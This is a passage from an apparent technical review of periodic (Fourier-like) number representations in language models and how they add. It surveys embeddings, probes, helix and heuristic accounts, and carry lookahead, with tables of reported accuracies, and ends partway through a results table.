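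Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, used an Abacus-style code when fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. The code raised accuracy from zero with ordinary text to 73 per cent at 21 and 22 digits, and from zero to 34 per cent at 23 and 24 digits. The gain is large but falls far short of the fivefold extension in the 2024 work, whose models learned addition from scratch. Aligned digits make the rule easier to apply in new columns, but the model still has to carry out more steps correctly for longer numbers.

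### Building the periods into the number code

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a periodic code for whole numbers, which none of the failures so far involved. Their Fourier Number Embedding (*FoNE*) turns a whole number into a single token, with one sine-cosine pair for each digit and periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 567, the first pair is 7/10 of the way through its cycle, the second 67/100 and the third 567/1000. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) points out that addition then becomes a simple operation on each pair separately, as in the clock algorithm.

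Zhou and colleagues chose these periods because pretrained models have number features with period 10 and its divisors, although *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the same periods even in how often number tokens occur. Within the training range, FoNE needed 64 times less data than ordinary tokenization to reach 99 per cent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition. The version of *FoNE* at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports that a model with 38 million parameters outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with about a billion. xVal, an earlier method that scales one vector in proportion to the number and never repeats, scored 0.44 per cent on the same decimal sums, so a non-repeating code is evidently not enough for exact arithmetic.

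In one experiment, changing the base period from 10 to 5 reduced accuracy on decimal addition from 100 to 1.5 per cent. A wave with period 5 repeats within the ten digits, so 2 and 7 have the same phase, and the model confused them. These errors occurred inside the training range, where a model that struggled only with unfamiliar inputs should do well.

Numbers longer than those in training create a different problem for FoNE. Suppose a model trains on numbers below 1,000. If its longest period is 1,000, then 1,567 has exactly the same code as 567, and the modulo-1,000 error really would come from repetition. Adding a pair with period 10,000 makes the two codes differ. But numbers below 1,000 cover only the first 36 degrees of the new pair's circle, and 1,567 falls at about 56 degrees, a phase absent from training. The same problem occurs with RoPE's slow pairs.

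Very long numbers also need more coordinates. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 15 digits accurately, so Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting longer numbers into groups of five digits and placing the groups' codes side by side. Each group takes ten coordinates, so a number with one more group than any in training needs ten coordinates that training never used.

*FoNE* reports two tests on long numbers, but neither tests the code's periods beyond the training range. In the first, an eight-layer model trained on 60-digit sums reached 97.4 per cent accuracy on sums of up to 60 digits. In the second, models were trained on ten digits and tested on up to 50, and the Fourier code improved the results of Abacus embeddings. But each digit was a separate token, so the Fourier code only had to represent the digits 0 to 9.

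Barman and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They added Fourier features of whole numbers and a feature for the number's size to the token vectors of pretrained models, and trained the models to keep numerical information in their internal vectors. The table gives the percentage of sums that were exactly correct.

| Model | Longest trained number | Number code | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
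|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | Text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | Text and Fourier | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Text and Fourier | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Text and Fourier | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The periods explain little of this decline. The longest default period was $10^{12}$, so the Fourier features already repeated many times within the 15 to 30 digits used in training, and numbers a few digits longer introduced no new phases. However, the number of text tokens, the size feature and the length of the answer all exceeded their training ranges.

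Better periodic information didn't prevent the failure either. Barman and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit of the sum from Llama's internal vector just before the answer. For numbers below 1,000, it succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time with text alone and 84.8 per cent after the Fourier training. Yet three digits beyond its training range, the Fourier-trained model solved only about one sum in a thousand.

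### Rules that are themselves periodic

In the experiments above, the correct answer doesn't repeat as numbers grow. A network might do better when the rule it must learn is periodic. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built the Coper benchmark to test this in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* Each problem gives two short sequences of digits. The model must repeat both until they end together, add them position by position and keep the last digit of each total. For 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, the correct output is 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5.

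Training used pairs of sequences with 4 to 14 digits each, except pairs in which both sequences had 8 to 11 digits. One test used these excluded pairs, and another used pairs in which at least one sequence had fewer than 4 or more than 14 digits. The table gives the percentage of correct digits, which would be about 10% for guessing. FANformer is a transformer with added Fourier components, and RWKV is a recurrent network, which processes the sequence step by step.

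| Model | Layers | Trained pairs | Missing pairs inside the range | Pairs outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
| Transformer | 5 | 99.8 | 36.4 | 24.4 |
| Transformer | 7 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 32.7 |
| FANformer | 5 | 89.5 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| RWKV | 5 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 60.4 |

The three-layer transformer does almost as badly on pairs left out of training inside the range as on pairs outside it. It had seen each length in those missing pairs with other partners, so its failure suggests that it had not learned a rule it could apply to new combinations. Larger models do better, mostly inside the range. Denser training data also helps, raising the three-layer model's score on missing pairs to 56.5 per cent but leaving its score outside the range at 22.7 per cent. RWKV never mastered the training pairs, but its accuracy hardly depends on whether a pair was in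 the training data.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to RoPE. They argue that it can represent a repeating sequence, because the distances between matching positions stay the same, but not a rule with a different period. Their numerical example is a single RoPE pair with period 4, which cannot track remainders after division by 3. The example is correct for one pair, but RoPE has many, and a transformer also computes with the tokens themselves. They acknowledge that their argument leaves out the rest of the attention mechanism.

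In a simpler task, models saw more than two cycles of a repeating sequence and had to continue it. After training on periods 4 to 10, except 7, a model with RoPE handled period 7 well, while the accuracy of a model with a sinusoidal code dropped considerably. Both did worse at periods outside the trained range, although RoPE stayed well ahead overall.

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) explains why ordinary networks don't continue a periodic function beyond the training range. It studied networks that receive a number directly as a quantity. Many such networks use the activation function $\max(0, x)$, which is two straight pieces joined at a corner. A sum of finitely many such functions has a last corner, beyond which the output is a straight line. A network can therefore fit a sine wave closely between −10 and 10 but follow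 a straight line soon after leaving that range. With the activation function tanh, which levels off, the output becomes constant instead. Ziyin and colleagues proposed adding a wave to the activation function, in its simplest form $x + \sin^2 x$, which allowed networks to continue periodic patterns.

Here the network fails to repeat when its target does, which is the reverse of the problem with periodic codes. Liu and colleagues report a similar failure in a transformer trained on $y = \sin x$ between $-3\pi$ and $3\pi$, and FANformer also failed despite its Fourier components. But these models receive $x$ as a string of digits, so the argument about straight lines doesn't apply directly. The training range ends at about 9.42, so no training example had two digits before the decimal point, as every number from 10 onwards does. The models may have failed for the same reason as those that ignored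 the thousands digit.

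## Periodic features in the number representations of language models

Most of the models in the previous section were trained only on arithmetic. Language models learn numbers from ordinary text, and researchers find periodic patterns in the vectors that represent those numbers.

### Fourier transforms and probes

The vector that first replaces a token, before any layer runs, is called the token's embedding. Llama 3's embeddings for the integers from 0 to 999 form a list of $N = 1000$ vectors, $x_0$ to $x_{999}$. A Fourier transform over this list measures how strongly the vectors vary at a frequency of $\nu$ turns per step, which is a period of $1/\nu$:

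$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}$$

Suppose one coordinate is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Multiplying it by a wave with period 2 gives +1 every time, so the 1,000 terms add up to 1,000. With a wave of period 10, the terms cancel to zero. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the power at that frequency, and a spike is a peak that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies.

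A spike describes the list as a whole. To measure how much information a single vector contains about its number, researchers fit a probe, a small separate model that predicts the number from the vector. A linear probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Researchers fit the weights on some numbers and test them on others, because a probe can memorise its training set.

### A probe made of sine waves

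Earlier linear probes gave estimates that correlated with the true value but rarely hit it exactly. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argued that the fault lay with the probes, since number embeddings look wavelike. For an embedding $x$, their sinusoidal probe gives each candidate integer $n$ the score

$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{out}}\, s_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

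Here $s_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $n$ at many frequencies. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 coordinates, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps $s_n$ into the same space, and the probe predicts the integer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the two matrices. The probe can decode the embedding of 42 even if that embedding was left out of training, because $s_{42}$ is already defined.

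Kadlčík and colleagues held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time and tested the probe on those. The probe recovered almost every number exactly across Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little regularity and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic on numbers below 1,000 evidently doesn't require regular waves in the embeddings. The model may still form them in later layers, which this study did not probe.

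In models that do have the pattern, departures from it seem to cause some errors. The probe failed on Llama 3 1B's tokens for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe could decode them. The error rate then fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving any of the four, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. Four tokens are a tiny sample, and most of the errors remained.

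Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from these three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. The exact figure means little, because they chose 63 as the largest number that gave perfect agreement, but tokens other than numbers showed no such agreement.

They also tracked the code across the layers of six models, using recipes, medical codes and other ordinary text as input. Sinusoidal probes recovered unseen numbers with more than 80 per cent accuracy in nearly all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted on one middle layer also worked on the others. But probes fitted only on arithmetic prompts did not carry over to ordinary text.

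### Spikes without usable remainders

Shared frequencies are weaker evidence than accurate decoding, because a spike can appear where no model has learned anything. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word vectors. The same spikes appear in a plain count of how often each number token occurs in a training corpus. Writers favour round numbers, so the counts rise at multiples of 5 and 10, which is enough to produce a spike.

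A network that uses a period of 10 needs more than that. It needs to be able to tell numbers ending in 7 from numbers ending in 8. Fu and colleagues tested this with linear probes that predict a number's remainder after division by $T$, and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect probe:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

They also proved a theorem about the gap between the two properties. Group the numbers by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the vectors. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, the periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on. Then

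$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2$$

The power thus measures how far apart the group averages are. If it is zero, the averages are the same, and a probe that relies on differences between them does no better than chance. Fu and colleagues state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong, because groups with the same average can still differ in how skewed they are.

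The second half of the theorem matters more here. However large the power is, the groups may still be impossible to separate, because the numbers within each group can be widely spread. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate. Write a number as $10m + r$, so that 47 has $m = 4$ and $r = 7$, and place it at

$$x = 5r + Bm$$

With $B = 0.03$, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those that end in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on, so the ten groups form separate clusters. With $B = 31$, the number 10 is at 31, 7 is at 35 and 11 is at 36, and the last digits are mixed together along the whole line. A linear classifier with ten classes can only cut the line into ten intervals, so its accuracy is at most about 11 per cent. Yet the power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because the group averages are equally far apart.

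Real networks show the same contrast. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, including an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network) and Gated DeltaNet (a modern recurrent design). The table gives kappa in per cent.

| System | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
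| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Raw token counts | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variation was about a hundred times smaller along the direction that best separates the last digits. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, which suggests that its embeddings hold little information about numbers beyond their frequency. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, fixed much of the problem, but a shallower LSTM without them did no better than the original.

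The training text also matters. The next table shows how the transformer's last-digit score changed when Fu and colleagues removed information from its training text or limited what it could attend to. The spikes remained after every change.

| Training condition | Last digit, kappa (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can attend to another number | 45.0 |
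| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, same overall frequencies | about 0 |

Models therefore learn a usable representation of a number's last digit partly from the words around the number and partly from other numbers nearby. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights in training, has a smaller effect. Replacing Muon with the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72, but raised the score of another architecture, Mamba-2, from 77 to 80.

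The periodic features in released models still carry information about numbers. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, also scored 84 for remainders after division by 7 and 92 for division by 9, while GPT-2 was at chance for both. A large model can therefore have information about more than the decimal periods. Remainders after division by 5, 7, 8 and 9 would together identify any whole number below 2,520.

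### Where the decimal periods come from

Arithmetic can produce the same periods without any text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. Each token of the answer is then

$$c = (a + b + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers. Every such token poses a problem of modular addition, like those that led to the clock algorithm, and the models learned near-perfect remainders for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, nothing ever wrapped around, and the remainders stayed near chance.

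The periods also changed with the numeral system. Training on base 15 produced representations of remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while training on base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

### One circle per digit

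Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. It might answer 633 or 823 where 833 was correct, but seldom 834. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in one digit. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units digit differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a number line, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been easiest, because they are furthest apart.

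They then fitted a circular probe for each digit. For a digit $t$ in base $b$, they trained the probe to map the token's vector to the point $t/b$ of the way round a circle.

The probes read the last token's vector for each number up to 2,000, with 200 numbers held out for testing. In base 10, they got every digit of a held-out number right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was 20 per cent or less. Probes that represented the whole value as a point on a single circle were right less than 1 per cent of the time.

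Mistral's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the last token of 1375 is only a 5. The probe succeeds at that token, which means that attention had already brought information about the other digits there. The two models end up with similar information although their tokenizers differ.

The results of these probes fit both a separate circle for the tens digit and a smooth wave with period 100. On such a wave, the numbers ending in 70 to 79 span 32.4 degrees, less than the 36 degrees between neighbouring digits on the probe's circle. After a fixed rotation, which the probe can learn, all of these numbers would lie closest to 7. The same holds for the hundreds digit and a wave with period 1,000. The base-10 and Fourier accounts are therefore compatible, and both have bounded periods. A single circle with period 2,000 may have failed only because it was too imprecise, since neighbouring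 numbers on it are 0.18 degrees apart.

The vectors also contain non-periodic information about a number's size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used a linear probe to recover the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B, with a median error of 2.3 per cent on artificial prompts and 19 per cent on scientific papers. An estimate accurate to 2.3 per cent easily distinguishes 7 from 1,007, but not 1,000,007 from 1,001,007. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between number vectors, against 8 to 15 per cent for its digit count. That comparison doesn't bear on Levy and Geva's circles, because 120 and 170 have the same number of digits.

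### Numbers that span several tokens

Llama 3 splits 1234567 into the tokens 123, 456 and 7. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of such a number can be recovered from the vector of its last token. They put numbers of two to six tokens, from $10^3$ to $10^{18}$, into news text and fitted sinusoidal probes to predict each earlier token from that vector, choosing among the integers from 0 to 999. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 99 per cent for the token just before the last. It dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

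The probes decoded the individual pieces, not the value of the whole number. In the example, they would recover 456 and 123 separately from the vector of the token 7. Each piece has its own bounded code, and the last vector holds several of these codes at once. Probes with only 1,000 possible answers couldn't have detected a wave with a period of a million, so the experiment doesn't rule one out, but its results can be explained without one.

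Fu and colleagues probed for the remainders of numbers up to 999,999. In Llama 3 8B, a probe recovered the remainder after division by 1,000 from the last token's vector with a kappa of 92. For a six-digit number, Llama 3's last token is the last three digits, which determine this remainder. If the numbers were sampled evenly from the range, nine in ten had six digits. Fu and colleagues nevertheless regard this as a hard test, because the last token alone doesn't determine the whole number. Probes for the remainder after division by 7, which depends on both tokens, performed at chance.

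Extrapolating to longer numbers is a different problem when each token has its own bounded code. Every token from 0 to 999 occurs in training, so the embeddings of a twelve-digit number contain no unseen phase. The whole code doesn't repeat either, since 1,007 becomes 100 and 7 while 2,007 becomes 200 and 7. A very long number is new in how many tokens the model has to keep in order and combine. If the model lost the first token of 1,007, it would be left with 7. The code would seem to have repeated, but the error would come from the lost token. Such errors should increase when the number gains a token, at a thousand, a million and a billion, and not at multiples of a wave's period.

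Qwen2.5 tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, as does Gemma 4 according to *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026). Such models have even smaller token codes and must combine more tokens per number.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on three-digit sums and independently varied how the question and the answer were tokenized. When the answer was a single token, probes at the equals sign could decode all three of its digits by the last layer. When the model wrote one digit at a time, units first, the probes could decode only the units digit, and accuracy on the other two was near chance. When it wrote the hundreds digit first, the later digits became partly decodable, because the model needs them to work out the carry. How the question was tokenized made little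 difference.

### Decoding and use

A model may not use information that a probe finds in its internal vectors. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as with $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. Linear probes on the models' internal vectors chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B nearly always named the second number.

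A failed probe is equally weak evidence that information is absent. Štefánik and colleagues also tried TunedLens, a general tool that translates a model's internal vectors into predicted tokens, on the multi-token numbers. It recovered the preceding piece at most half the time, while the sinusoidal probe recovered it 99 per cent of the time. Even when no probe can find a piece in the last vector, the model can still use attention to go back to the earlier token.

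Changing a vector and observing the output is a more direct test. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the number's vector along the two directions of one digit's probe. This should move that digit by 5, so an edit to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. Comparable edits with a linear probe succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit code evidently affects the output, but the low success rate is consistent with other copies of the number elsewhere in the vector.

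When a model got a problem wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its vectors towards the sinusoidal pattern of the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division. Because the researchers supplied the answer, the result shows that later layers can use such a code, but not that a poor code caused the original mistakes.

Models' arithmetic errors provide mixed evidence for periodic codes. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 93 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. A code with a separate component of period 2 could produce this pattern. Llama 3.2 3B got the parity right only at the chance rate, even when spaces between the digits made it read them one at a time. Yet Fu and colleagues could separate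 odd from even numbers perfectly in its embeddings. Llama solved only a quarter of the problems, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that so much guessing may have hidden the effect.

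## How language models add with periodic features

Researchers can test whether a model uses its periodic features by altering them while it adds and recording how the answer changes. Most of these experiments use numbers that fit in one token. In that range, models combine a rough estimate of the answer's size with its exact remainder, and they don't need to carry digits until the answer needs a second token.

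### Filtering out fast or slow waves

In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The questions used words, as in "Put together 15 and 93". The model solved 99.7 per cent of the sums held out for testing. The researchers also decoded a provisional answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom correct but often within 10 of the right number.

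Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Both adjust the score of every candidate answer from 0 to 520, and a Fourier transform of these adjustments across the candidates shows which waves they contain. For 15 + 93, the feed-forward network in layer 33 mainly raised the scores of even numbers, while attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Across the test set, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The feed-forward networks also added slow waves.

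As a simplified example, suppose that waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5, 10 and 520 all have height 1 and peak at 108. Their total is 5 at 108, 0.31 at 109 and 4.99 at 118. The four fast waves lower the total at neighbouring numbers, but they all repeat every ten steps, so only the slow wave separates 108 from 118. The real model has several slow waves, which widen the gap between the totals at 108 and 118.

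Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones from the layers' output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Filtered part of each layer | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Feed-forward network | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward networks, the model still got the units digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from attention instead caused only errors smaller than 6. Removing them from both parts did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the feed-forward networks evidently supply some of the remainder too.

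The high-frequency periodic features came from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL trained only on the addition problems developed none of them. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were off by at most 2. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

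Other models make errors that fit this account. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers, 73 per cent of Phi-2's, 87 per cent of PaLM 2's and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. On its own this is weak evidence for periodic features, because a model that added digit by digit and got the tens digit wrong would also be off by a multiple of 10.

### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that had no extra training on arithmetic. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. They described the vector of a number $a$ as a generalized helix:

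$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ comes from a regression. The bracket contains nine values, one for the linear coordinate and two for each wave.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses this structure by replacing one internal vector and measuring the effect on the output. For example, while the model processes 20 + 14, the vector for 20 might be replaced with the helix's version of the vector for 35. If the helix contains the information needed for addition, the model's score for the answer 49 should rise. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. "Nine components" is a generic baseline that keeps the nine directions in which the vectors vary most.

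| Task | Helix | Nine components | Waves only | Polynomial | True vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $a$ and $b$ | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtract 23 from $a$ | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Divide $a$ by 5, rounding down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| Multiply $a$ by 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
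| Solve $x-a=0$ | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the true vector's effect, compared with 73 per cent for the generic baseline. It also works for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to shuffled numbers has no effect. But it does worse than the baseline on division, multiplication and the equation, so the vectors must contain useful information that the helix does not capture.

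GPT-J performs the addition in four steps:

1. It represents each operand as a helix at that operand's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. Feed-forward networks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for the crucial third step is indirect. At some layers, the nine-value helix of $a+b$ captures the last token's vector better than 27 generic components do. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the products of sines and cosines that the clock algorithm needs. The helix of $a+b$ also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, and they suspect that this model uses additional methods.

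Adding along the linear coordinate alone would be too imprecise. Although a straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), adding positions along it gives the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100. The model itself gets more than 80 per cent right.

### The break at 100

These results cover a narrow range of numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, all of them single tokens, the main direction of variation in GPT-J's vectors jumped at 100. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the spectrum of the whole range, so the jump probably affects the information about size. A helix fitted to two-digit numbers therefore can't simply be extended to three digits, even though the training data contained plenty of three-digit numbers.

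Sums of two-digit numbers reach 198, which allows a small test of whether the model confuses numbers at which the waves repeat. For example, 30 and 130 have the same phase in all four waves. Confusing such pairs would make answers wrong by 100, but 45.7 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were too small by 10 and 27.9 per cent were too large by 10. Many of the neurons that directly affect the answer also have an effect with period 200, which would help the model distinguish 30 from 130.

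Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute errors of 10 to the step that turns the helix into scores. The scores most often vary with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also score highly. Scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers are more often too low than too high. Failing to carry could also make answers 10 too small, but those errors should then be concentrated in sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant concentration.

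The fast waves take the same values at 108 and 118, so the periodic code helps explain which wrong answer the model gives. But these errors occur on small, familiar numbers, and they arise because the slow waves separate the candidate answers too weakly.

### Heuristics instead of a clock

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They examined individual neurons in the feed-forward networks of four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and found that each important neuron responds to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even operand, or to a number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Each neuron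 adds a little to the score of 158, the correct answer, and together they make that score the highest.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of them matched at least one heuristic. The match was loose, since it required only a 60 per cent overlap with a category the researchers had defined by hand. Stronger evidence came from switching off all the neurons matched to one heuristic, which cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

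The problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than those it solved, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

The heuristics and the helix overlap considerably. A neuron that detects even numbers follows a wave with period 2. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 could follow the crest of a slower wave, with the activation function cutting off the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted sums of waves and retained about 75 per cent of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute but regard them as only one component.

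Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, also adds along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum as near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together the paths give 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit intact. Suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, which is harder to explain. Some of the model's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't correspond to waves. The model described the school method of carrying the 1 when asked how it had reached the answer, although it had not used that method.

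In all these accounts, the model works out the sum's approximate size and its exact remainder in parallel, then combines them. This makes carrying unnecessary. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the answer is the number closest to the estimate that has the right units digit.

A test for even numbers works at any size, whereas a neuron that detects results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with 1,165. But the model's vocabulary limits both sooner. Llama 3 has no single token for 1,203, so it has to write that answer as several tokens, however long its waves are.

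### Carries between tokens

When an answer spans several tokens, the model generates the leading part first, before the digits that determine whether to carry. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer model trained on addition processed different digits in parallel streams, but still made large errors on one rare type of sum.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied how pretrained models anticipate carries. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. Since 7 + 5 does, the answer is 402 rather than 392. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B write one digit at a time and must choose between 3 and 4 before working through the rest. At that point, linear probes could recover the answer's units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, but did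 notably better on the tens digit.

Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one column ahead. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in the next column and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could enter it, which is 1 when there are two operands. The predicted carry is then one of two values:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

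With two operands, these differ only when $t = 9$, and the model then has to guess. A test of this gave each model 100 sums for each of five carrying patterns. The table shows the percentage of sums in which the first digit was right.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Units carry, tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
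| Tens carry directly | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| Tens make 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

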